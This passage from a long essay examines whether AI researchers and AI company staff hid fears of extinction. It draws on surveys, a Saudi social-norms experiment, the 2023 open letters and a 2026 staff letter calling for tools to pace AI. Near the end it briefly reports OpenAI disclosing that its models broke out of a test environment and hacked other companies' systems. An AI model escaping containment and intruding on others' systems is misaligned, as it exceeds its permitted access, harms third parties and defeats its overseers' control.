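The closest thing to newer data covers a much narrower group. In spring 2024, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, reported on about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. These researchers overestimated how alarmed their colleagues were. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also expected their colleagues to be more pessimistic about the prospects for alignment research than the survey found.

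Neither question was about extinction, and someone can expect AGI soon without fearing it. Berg and colleagues also recruited almost entirely through two online forums where many people worry about AI, so their respondents may have been thinking of the people who post there most. But if alignment researchers were hiding alarm from each other, one would expect the opposite errors.

No published survey appears to have measured what staff at frontier AI companies think their colleagues believe about extinction, so the available evidence is testimony. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He was describing other people's beliefs as well as his own. He probably knows his own team's views well, but people who chose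 to work on safety are a poor guide to the rest of the company. Neel Nanda's 2025 guess about how many company staff would publicly call for a shutdown was about what they would say, not what they think.

### What happened when Saudi men learned the truth

Correcting a mistaken belief about other people can change what someone does. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested this in Riyadh, where few married women worked outside the home and husbands commonly made the final decision about whether their wives did.

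In October 2017 they brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. They answered an anonymous survey on their phones, with every other chair turned round so that neighbours couldn't see the screens. In the survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. About three-quarters guessed too low.

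A randomly chosen half of the men then saw a chart of how the men in their session had actually answered. All the men then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matches women with jobs.

| Outcome | Men who saw no chart | Men who saw the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up his wife for the service | 23% | about 32% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home, three to five months later | 6% | about 16% |
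| Wife had an interview for such a job | 1% | about 6% |

The rise in sign-ups came entirely from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support for working women. Their sign-up rate rose from 21 percent to about 33 percent, while the chart made no difference to the other men. This is strong evidence that the correction itself mattered, because a general nudge in favour of working women should have affected both groups.

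The later results are a little weaker because they rely on what husbands said by telephone, and about a quarter of the men dropped out or could not be matched to their earlier answers. Bursztyn and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of wives who had jobs outside the home, though the experiment was too small to detect a modest one.

They also checked whether the men had told the researchers what they wanted to hear. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 82 percent agreed openly with the same statement. A list experiment, which concealed individual answers, put the figure at 80 percent, so the private support seems to have been real. A later survey of students at a university in Riyadh, described in *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns when the questions were about how a mother's job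 affects her family. People can misjudge their neighbours' views on one question and not on a closely related one, so findings about how well researchers guess their colleagues' views on nuclear-scale catastrophe may not carry over to extinction.

### Would the same thing work on researchers?

The Saudi correction worked on men who had underestimated other men's support. On the 2022 figures, NLP researchers as a group did not underestimate their colleagues' concern about catastrophe. A researcher who had guessed that 50 percent shared her concern would learn that fewer did, and might become more cautious about voicing it.

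The Saudi men also learned that they belonged to a large majority, whereas a worried NLP researcher would learn that most of her colleagues disagreed with her. If she had thought that only one in ten shared her view, learning that one in three did might still encourage her, but it would not show that speaking was safe. An organiser could pick a more encouraging number, such as the 70 percent of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 who wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but that opinion is much milder than a fear that everyone will die.

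Signing up for the job service cost a man $5, and he didn't have to announce it. His neighbours might eventually notice that his wife had a job, so he had some reason to care about their opinion, which he learned from the chart. An employee of an AI company who speaks to a newspaper has to consider not only her peers but also the press office and senior managers, whose reactions may not change when she learns that most of her team agrees with her.

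Another difference is that a researcher who hears that a third of her field considers a catastrophe plausible may become more worried herself, as in an informational cascade. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the chart, so they can't rule out that it changed a few of their minds. They think this effect was minor because nearly all the men already supported women's right to work. It could be large among AI researchers, so anyone repeating the experiment with them would need to ask for their private beliefs before and after.

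In one respect, the Saudi result is more encouraging than the theory of common knowledge would suggest. Many men changed their behavior after seeing the chart on their own phones, even though they could not be sure who else had seen it. They could do this because a man could sign up his wife without waiting for his neighbours to do the same. Private information about colleagues might similarly be enough to help a researcher answer honestly in an interview, but it would not be enough for a researcher who will sign an open letter only if others do.

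Bursztyn and colleagues found that misjudgments were very small among men who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives, and very large among those who rarely did. If researchers are similar, their errors would have been worst when extinction was an embarrassing subject, and should have shrunk once people began to argue about it openly. The errors could still be large where people discuss the danger only with colleagues they expect to agree.

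## Did the 2023 statements free others to speak?

In spring 2023, two open letters and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google drew wide attention to the dangers of AI. The organisers of both letters said they wanted to make it easier for worried people to speak. If they succeeded, some researchers who had kept quiet should have begun to talk without having changed their private beliefs.

### Ten weeks in 2023

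The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. It raised propaganda and job losses in the same paragraph, and never used the word "extinction".

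Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, never expected an immediate pause. He told Semafor's Reed Albergotti that there had been "a huge amount of pent up anxiety" about AI, which people hid for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers", and that his main goal was "to make people feel safe having the conversation" (*Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, 2023). Tegmark said this six months after the letter, when it was obvious that nobody had paused, so he had a reason to describe his goal this way. But the institute had made a similar claim within days of the letter, writing in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter had given voice to "a huge undercurrent of concern", including among top AI researchers.

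Tegmark said he had learned of this anxiety by talking with AI researchers and the heads of technology companies, according to AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter*. He named none of them, and people who discuss AI with him may be more worried than most.

The letter didn't end the ridicule. In April, Krueger described a White House press conference at which the press secretary couldn't help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI.

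Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, left Google at the end of April. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and Reuters gave that reason in its headline, *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023). He has since put more weight on his age. He told an interviewer from the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that at 75 he mainly wanted to retire, and that he chose the exact date so he could talk freely about AI safety at a conference.

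These accounts are compatible. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reported on that conference and gave both Hinton's age and his change of mind as reasons for leaving Google. Hinton says that Google encouraged him to stay and work on safety, and that he held back partly because of what he felt he owed his employer. "You kind of censor yourself," he said, because damaging the company feels wrong "even if you could get away with it". Someone who saw only the headline might miss this and conclude that researchers had to resign before they could speak.

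In Kuran's theory, the reputational payoff depends on how other people react, whereas Hinton was mostly describing loyalty. A worried engineer who sees a list of signatures can feel more confident that her colleagues won't laugh at her, but she won't feel less disloyal about speaking out.

Hinton also doesn't describe hiding his fear for years, though he may have kept quiet for some months. In an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. The San Juan Daily Star dates the change to 2022. Hinton remembers "a eureka month or two" around the release of ChatGPT that November, though he had seen similar systems inside Google a year earlier. One of Google's models had explained why a joke was funny, which he had long considered a sign of real understanding. His own research had also convinced him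 that digital systems have a great advantage over brains, because identical copies of a model can each train on different data and then pool what they have learned.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

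### A sentence that was easy to sign

From the start, the Center for AI Safety wanted the statement to create common knowledge and make such concerns easier to voice. On the day of publication, DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble's remark that voicing them was difficult. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. He added that even people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

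Hendrycks was describing both preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance. The 2022 survey of NLP researchers found little sign of pluralistic ignorance about catastrophe, but he may still have been right about company executives, or about extinction itself.

The statement was only 22 words long because Hendrycks wanted signatures from experts who disagreed about the particular risks and about what to do. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. It would probably also have lost him most of his signatories. Suppose 90 percent of worried researchers would accept each proposal, and that their objections to different proposals are independent. Then only about 4 percent would accept all 30. The actual loss would be smaller, because people sign statements they partly disagree with, but each added proposal would give someone a reason to refuse.

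The pause letter made one large demand, and few people at the leading AI companies signed it. Sam Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He later signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that this statement was hardly more nuanced.

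| | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make reducing extinction risk a global priority |
| Uses the word "extinction" | No | Yes |
| Support from leading AI companies | Few signatures | Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and some of their staff |

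The order in which people signed probably helped too. Hendrycks's organisation first shared the statement with a few prominent experts, including Hinton. The statement then reached several of the major companies, where some employees signed. An engineer who signed in mid-May took little immediate risk, because her name wasn't public yet. When the list came out, it also included hundreds of other people, perhaps even her chief executive.

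A list can create common knowledge only if readers trust the names on it. In March, people shared the Future of Life Institute's letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added false signatures. The institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures, although a study from spring 2023 reports more than 50,000. The organisers of the later statement verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

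According to the same press release, no leaders from Meta had signed. The best-known absentee was Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He dissented openly, saying that he "completely" disagreed with the idea that machines would dominate humans, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*.

An OpenAI engineer who signed was agreeing with her chief executive, while a Meta engineer who signed would have been contradicting LeCun, his chief scientist. The Meta engineer's signature would therefore be much better evidence of real worry. The absence of Meta's leaders from the list of signatories could mean that they agreed with LeCun, or that they didn't want to oppose him in public.

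### Signing without agreeing

MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed, for a university course paper titled *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Participants included computer scientists, law professors and company executives on five continents. About three-quarters of those emailed contributed nothing, and the sample left out anyone who had refused to sign.

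Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Most didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter seemed to warn of, though a few feared extinction above all. Some hardly agreed with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

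They signed mainly because they thought companies were moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped to reach regulators or the public. Others hoped to help the companies themselves, and Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Their own worries included misinformation, unemployment, fraud and the power of a few large firms. James Koppel, who did fear extinction, thought even a 1 percent chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

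Baeza-Yates explained that the letter "had a potential for public impact" because of who else was signing. In the example of the ten researchers, each new voice led others to speak by making it less dangerous. Baeza-Yates joined because the famous names made his own signature more useful, which belongs to the intrinsic part of Kuran's sum. A list can therefore grow quickly even if nobody on it was ever afraid to speak.

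Struckman and Kupiec don't list relief at finally being able to speak among the signatories' main motives. But the people in their sample were among the letter's earliest signatories, so this doesn't show that the letter freed nobody to speak. The institute had approached hundreds of experts weeks before publishing the letter, and people who agree to sign that early need the least encouragement. Anyone the letter freed would probably have spoken later and would not be in the sample.

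Interviewees approved what Struckman and Kupiec wrote about them, and most gave their names. Critics had loudly attacked the letter by then, so a professor might have found it comfortable to say that he had never believed the frightening parts. But anonymous participants also distanced themselves from the letter, and people who only wanted to protect their reputations would probably not have admitted to signing something they disagreed with.

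These findings concern a long letter that covered many dangers, whereas the Center for AI Safety's sentence was about extinction. People are less likely to endorse that claim unintentionally, but they still read the sentence in different ways. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who signed it, wrote on his blog soon afterwards that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than the word "extinction".

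Two of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, Andrew Barto and Phillip Isola, signed both documents. Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, had told them in May that he was "most worried about the weaponization of this technology", and had mentioned regulating advanced AI as strictly as nuclear weapons. He may have signed the Center for AI Safety's statement because he also feared extinction, or because he wanted governments to treat AI as seriously as nuclear war for other reasons. Barto, a pioneer of training AI systems by reward, had a worry closer to the usual argument for extinction risk. He said that a system will optimise whatever objective its designers specify, and that they can't know the result beforehand.

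### Were the executives sincere?

Some critics thought the statement reflected business interests more than fear. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to people who shout "hold me back!" and called their warning a bluff.

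The best evidence for this suspicion is that the executives mostly ignored the pause letter, which would have set their companies' work back at least six months, but signed the later statement, which committed them to nothing. A chief executive who wanted to appear responsible, or to make his product sound powerful, would have made the same choice.

Someone who was sincerely afraid but thought a pause unworkable would also sign the second document and not the first, so doing that is weak evidence of insincerity. Hinton had no company to promote by then, and Brown reported that he too thought it naive to expect development to stop, because companies and countries were competing. The commercial motive also explains little about why retired professors like Barto signed. Rushkoff himself told Popular Science that the signatories, or at least most of them, meant well.

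Baker's other complaint was that talk of extinction distracts the public and regulators from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and exploited labour. Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to address only present harms. The Future of Life Institute had likewise written in March that people could work on both kinds of danger. This dispute is mostly about priorities, since even a completely sincere signatory could distract people. But it does show that the statement couldn't make it socially safe for every researcher to speak frankly. Someone who had once risked ridicule for sounding like science fiction might now risk disapproval for sounding like an executive, if her closest colleagues agreed with Baker.

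### Relief, persuasion or conformity?

The average confidential estimate of the risk hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, although all three events happened between the two. This is evidence against the simple explanation that the new systems or the famous signatories frightened researchers in general.

Hinton and Bengio both say their views really changed, and both attribute the change to what the new systems could do. A few such changes among the most famous scientists can transform what newspapers report, so they could explain much of the public alarm even if few other researchers had been hiding worries or changed their minds.

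Confidential answers would also stay flat if the statements freed people who were already worried to speak, or if they led unworried people to conform in public. The first explanation requires more private worry beforehand than the second. In 2022, nearly half of the survey respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many may have come up with the number on the spot, but there was some private concern before the statements.

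Enough researchers were worried about AI for Hendrycks to fill the list with sincere signatures alone. Even on the lowest reading of the 2023 survey, about 6 percent of the people invited put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more. That is about 1,100 researchers, roughly three times the number of people who had signed the statement when it came out, not all of whom were researchers. Some signatures may still have been insincere, and the incentive to conform could have grown later, once worry had become respectable.

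Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers voiced fear of extinction before and after 30 May, so the prediction about public worry is hard to test. The best-known signatories aren't good examples of people the statement freed, because they had already begun to speak. Stuart Russell had been warning about AI for years, Bengio had signed the pause letter, and Krueger and Hinton had spoken out that spring. Altman had told a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", though signing a statement that used the word "extinction" may have been a further step for an executive like him.

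The evidence that the pause letter freed others to speak has a similar problem. Olle Häggström, one of its signatories, told Analytics India Magazine that it had put the risk on the public agenda. But he had been talking about the subject for more than a decade, so he hardly needed the letter in order to speak. Albergotti's interview with Tegmark contains a broader claim, that politicians suddenly felt comfortable asking about the danger and the Senate began to hold hearings. That would be a real change since the laughter at the White House. But the hearing at which Altman spoke took place before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so attitudes had already begun to shift by then. GPT-4 had come out only days before the pause letter, which makes it hard to say how much of the shift the letter caused.

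The best evidence would come from a researcher who kept quiet before the statement, spoke soon after it and said the signatures were the reason. An email from before May 2023 in which the researcher admitted being afraid to speak would make that testimony much stronger. Tegmark, Hendrycks and later Bengio all described people with this fear, but none of them named anyone. Such people plausibly exist among the less famous signatories, for whom signing may have been the first public admission. There could be a handful of them or several hundred.

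If the statements made it easier to speak, they probably did so more in universities than in companies. A year after the statement, every current OpenAI employee who signed the *Right to Warn* letter did so anonymously. In June 2025 the podcaster Steven Bartlett told Hinton that people still working in the industry would talk in private but hesitated to speak openly. Bartlett invites such people onto his show, so he is in a position to know, although some may have had nothing they wanted to say on a podcast. Hinton replied that he had an advantage over them because he was older and unemployed, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

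## What did the 2026 letter from AI company staff show?

About a year after Hinton heard that people inside AI companies would talk only in private, more than a thousand of them signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. The signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, with AI systems building their successors. They saw "a real risk" that progress would then speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that competition made it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

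Outsiders rarely learn what AI company staff think about extinction risk. But the letter shows less about their fear of extinction than its many signatures suggest, because it asked for little and two of the companies supported it.

### Who signed, and when?

The list had 1,134 entries on the first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). It passed 1,200 the next day and had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, several of his Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter the day it appeared. Sam Altman was not on the list at that point, but he told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

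Meta's position had changed a lot since 2023, when Yann LeCun was its chief scientist. In 2026 its new chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks". The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 62 signers from Meta on the first day. Some of them might have signed a similar letter in 2023 if their chief scientist had.

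In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander credited two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with organising the letter. They had probably collected most of the signatures before publishing it, since 86 percent of the 2 August total was already there on the first day. Alexander didn't see Amodei's name when he first looked at the list, but it was there later that day. He suggested that Amodei had waited to avoid putting pressure on his staff, or that the organisers had kept him out of it until publication. Either way, many Anthropic employees apparently signed before their chief executive's name was public.

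Neither Axios nor Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains how the organisers confirmed that signers worked where they claimed. The organisers edited at least one entry by hand. An OpenAI researcher well known online as "roon" said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers thought his pseudonym was "cooler".

On the first day, 867 people signed by name and 267 anonymously, according to akrolsmir. In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the *Right to Warn* letter did so anonymously, whereas hundreds of OpenAI staff signed this one by name. Speaking out may have become much less risky, but the two letters are hard to compare because the first accused AI companies of silencing their staff, while OpenAI had helped to write the second.

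Even so, nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names. Many of them worked at Anthropic, where signing meant agreeing with the chief executive. They may have worried about strangers online, future employers or sceptical colleagues, or just wanted privacy.

### What share of researchers signed?

The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Trask's estimates in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

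| Company | Signers | People on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

These percentages are a poor guide to what share of researchers signed. People list their own employers on LinkedIn, so its headcounts include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, as well as anyone who has left a company and not updated their profile. Google employs many times more than 10,219 people, so that headcount can cover only part of the company, but the signers include people from other parts, such as Google Cloud.

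The counts of signers are rough too. Trask searched the web page for each company's name, which would count someone twice if their entry read "The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic". The signers also include recruiters, account executives and a company lawyer. Job titles aren't enough to separate the researchers from other staff, because hundreds of people gave none, and "Member of Technical Staff" can mean a researcher or an engineer.

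The share of technical staff who signed could be much higher than the table suggests. If 2,000 of the 5,567 people at Anthropic do technical work, and 450 of the 546 signers are among them, then 22.5 percent of the technical staff signed. If 4,000 people do technical work and 400 of them signed, the share is 10 percent.

Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and noted that far more than 4 percent of the biggest names had signed. Neel Nanda, who signed, was glad that this was "consensus across labs". Prominent people at several companies agreed, but on any plausible count most of the staff had not signed. Those who didn't sign may have opposed the letter, been afraid to sign it, or never seen it.

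### A slowdown, or the means to slow down?

Mowshowitz called the letter "masterfully worded". The signers asked the government to prepare for slowing AI down, and left open whether anyone should do so now. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and they did not use the word "extinction" or spell out how bad the worst outcome could be. Mowshowitz would have liked more explicit language, but he thought the organisers had said about as much as they could without losing important signatures.

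In 2023, Dan Hendrycks left policy proposals out of his statement on extinction so that people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. The organisers in 2026 requested preparations without mentioning extinction, so that people could sign even if they disagreed about how bad things could get.

Nate Soares thought they had given up too much and called the letter "softpedaling". He objected to its opening statement that a much better future is possible but "not guaranteed". Experts, he wrote, disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and if engineers disagreed similarly about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He was harsher about the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing that needed only a little extra care.

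He also complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" meant different things to different people. A politician might think of AI systems that break into other companies' computers, while a signer might mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, and defended the ambiguity as necessary for broad support.

The signers' comments show how wide a range of views the letter's wording covered. Drake Thomas's comments are in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, and the others are in akrolsmir's copy of the list.

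| Signer | Employer | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Drake Thomas | Anthropic | There is about a 40 percent chance of an outcome roughly as bad as extinction, or worse |
| Elizabeth Edwards-Appell | Anthropic | Building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them is "insane and suicidal" |
| David Clyde | OpenAI | Every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future is frightening |
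| Nate Kratzer | Meta | Good outcomes are the most likely, but the risk of catastrophe is high enough to take seriously |
| Danny Sawyer | Google | Slowing AI could do more harm than good, so anyone who tries it should plan first |
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The current pace is not yet dangerous, but it could become so |

Thomas warned that his numbers were very approximate and changed from day to day. But someone who had seen only his signature, which is no different from Hadfield's, would not have guessed that he thought an outcome as bad as extinction was almost as likely as not.

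Signing this letter probably wasn't falsification, if the test is what a reasonable listener ends up believing about the speaker. Most readers know that a joint letter is a compromise, and Thomas also published his own view. But only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left a comment on the site. Some of the rest may have been as frightened as Thomas and glad to have a mild sentence to sign, while others may have hardly been worried.

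Readers could also conclude that the signers wanted more than they did. The ABC11 headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented a request for tools as a demand for action. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he and most of the signers he knew wanted the means to prevent an enormous acceleration, and had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

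### Common knowledge of what?

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The Center for AI Safety gave the same purpose for its 2023 statement.

Other people thought the letter showed something stronger. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped staff in China and America would all see that the others thought "we need to slow this down". Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, believed its main purpose was to show that each American company might be willing to stop if the others did. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the letter also let everyone in these companies know that supporting a slowdown was "executive-suite-approved". This does not establish whether that approval pressed anyone to sign.

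Only Schulman's version matches what people signed. Hadfield didn't think the current pace was dangerous, so Klingner would be wrong to count him among those who thought AI had to slow down. The plotters in Naunihal Singh's account of coups relied on a similar mistake. If the letter leads company staff to overestimate their colleagues' alarm, they might find it easier to speak up, but they would be relying on support that may not exist.

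### What the signers did not ask for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding document, the Statement on Superintelligence. It listed human extinction among the dangers and called for a ban on developing AI that could outthink people at nearly everything, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 1,000 experts and public figures signed, including Hinton, Bengio and Prince Harry, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The prominent signers it mentioned included nobody then working at a frontier AI company, but it didn't count company staff, so some less prominent employees may have signed.

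| Document | Request | Mentions extinction | Support from leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training the most powerful systems for six months | No | Few signatures |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Make reducing extinction risk a global priority | Yes | Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Yes | None among the signers The Decoder named |
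| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Develop tools for slowing AI down | No | Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and over 1,000 other staff |

Company leaders signed a sentence about extinction in 2023, so the word itself can't have kept them from signing the other documents. They mostly did not sign the two requests that would have stopped someone's work, but they did sign the other two. This fits Nanda's autumn 2025 account of what company staff could say in public.

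The absence of AI company staff from the stronger documents is also consistent with an honest belief that stopping would be a mistake. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who signed the 2026 letter, wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping". He called it the first letter of its kind that he found "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government for something companies could not do on their own. If most of his colleagues agree with him, they are not hiding their views by leaving the stronger documents unsigned.

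In the same 2025 discussion, Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 company employees publicly called for shutting everything down. He and Soares were talking about people who would beg the world to stop every company, including their own. Less than a year later, more than 1,000 people had signed the 2026 letter, but it was about slowing AI, so it doesn't show that Nanda was wrong, and he could sign it without contradicting himself. He wrote that a change of pace might be needed and would take preparation, so having the option was "obviously good".

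The comments on the letter's site don't settle the matter either. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down "to survive", and a few others also wanted a slowdown soon. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban in the near future. None of the 70 commenters asked governments to shut every company down now. More than 50 of the signers may privately want that, but they could only have said so in a comment.

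Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger also signed the letter. Coxon resigned about two months later, and Hubinger has since put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. At least some signers were therefore much more frightened than the letter's wording suggested.

### Had events changed their minds?

On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into other companies' systems. According to Nolan, the incident appeared to have alarmed many people inside and outside the AI companies. People who had been calm in June might have signed in July because of what they learned from the incident.

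Many of the comments akrolsmir copied describe this kind of change. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years testing what AI systems can do, and still found the recent pace "a shock". Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were moving much faster than he had expected even a year earlier. His colleague Alex Cloud had stopped writing his own code within the past year and now gave high-level instructions to Claude, the company's AI model. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the OpenAI incident an "undeniable warning sign".

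None of the 70 comments says that the signer had been afraid to speak out until the letter. This suggests that signers were responding to new evidence rather than revealing worries they had hidden, but the support is only modest. Most signers left no comment, and those who did were writing to persuade politicians and the public, so few would have admitted that they had been afraid of their colleagues.

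The incident is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the letter's central idea was older. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June, according to Axios, and it cited its June research when it endorsed the letter. OpenAI also contributed to the wording, which must have taken some time. The organisers may have begun before the disclosure, and the disclosure may then have made more people willing to sign.

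Anthropic's earlier announcement also affects how much its employees' signatures reveal. The letter was close to what their employer had said the month before, so signing it took less courage than it would have at a company that opposed the idea. This may partly explain why Anthropic's share in Trask's table is about three times OpenAI's. Anthropic may also have attracted more worried people.

New evidence can also change some people's minds while making others more willing to reveal worries they already had. In July, OpenAI reported an example of AI escaping human control on its own computers, which made it harder for sceptical colleagues to dismiss the idea as science fiction. An engineer who had been worried for years might then have signed because colleagues were less likely to laugh at her, while another might have signed because he had changed his mind. Anonymous surveys of company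 staff in early July and again in August could have shown which was more common, but nobody appears to have published any.

### A legal cost of speaking

Several supporters of the letter had worried about antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote in her comment that antitrust rules were one obstacle to coordination. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discussed a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the letter and had let outside groups present it, partly to avoid antitrust trouble. He gave this theory maybe a 30 percent chance of being true.

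In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

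The suit names companies, so an engineer who signs a letter probably has little to fear from it directly. But company lawyers now have a reason to ask staff to say less. They have more reason to worry about an executive saying "we would slow down if our rivals did", which might seem to offer those rivals a deal, than about one saying that AI could kill everyone. If lawyers see it that way, executives will find it easier to express their fear than to say what they would be willing to do about it.

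## Did one resignation in September 2026 start a cascade?

Six weeks after signing the July letter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post that drew more than 100 million views. Several colleagues publicly agreed with him, and politicians in two countries responded within days. Most of the well-known researchers who spoke that week had already said something similar to smaller audiences, although the sequence looks like the chain in Kuran's model, in which each person who speaks frankly makes it safer for the next.

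### The order of events

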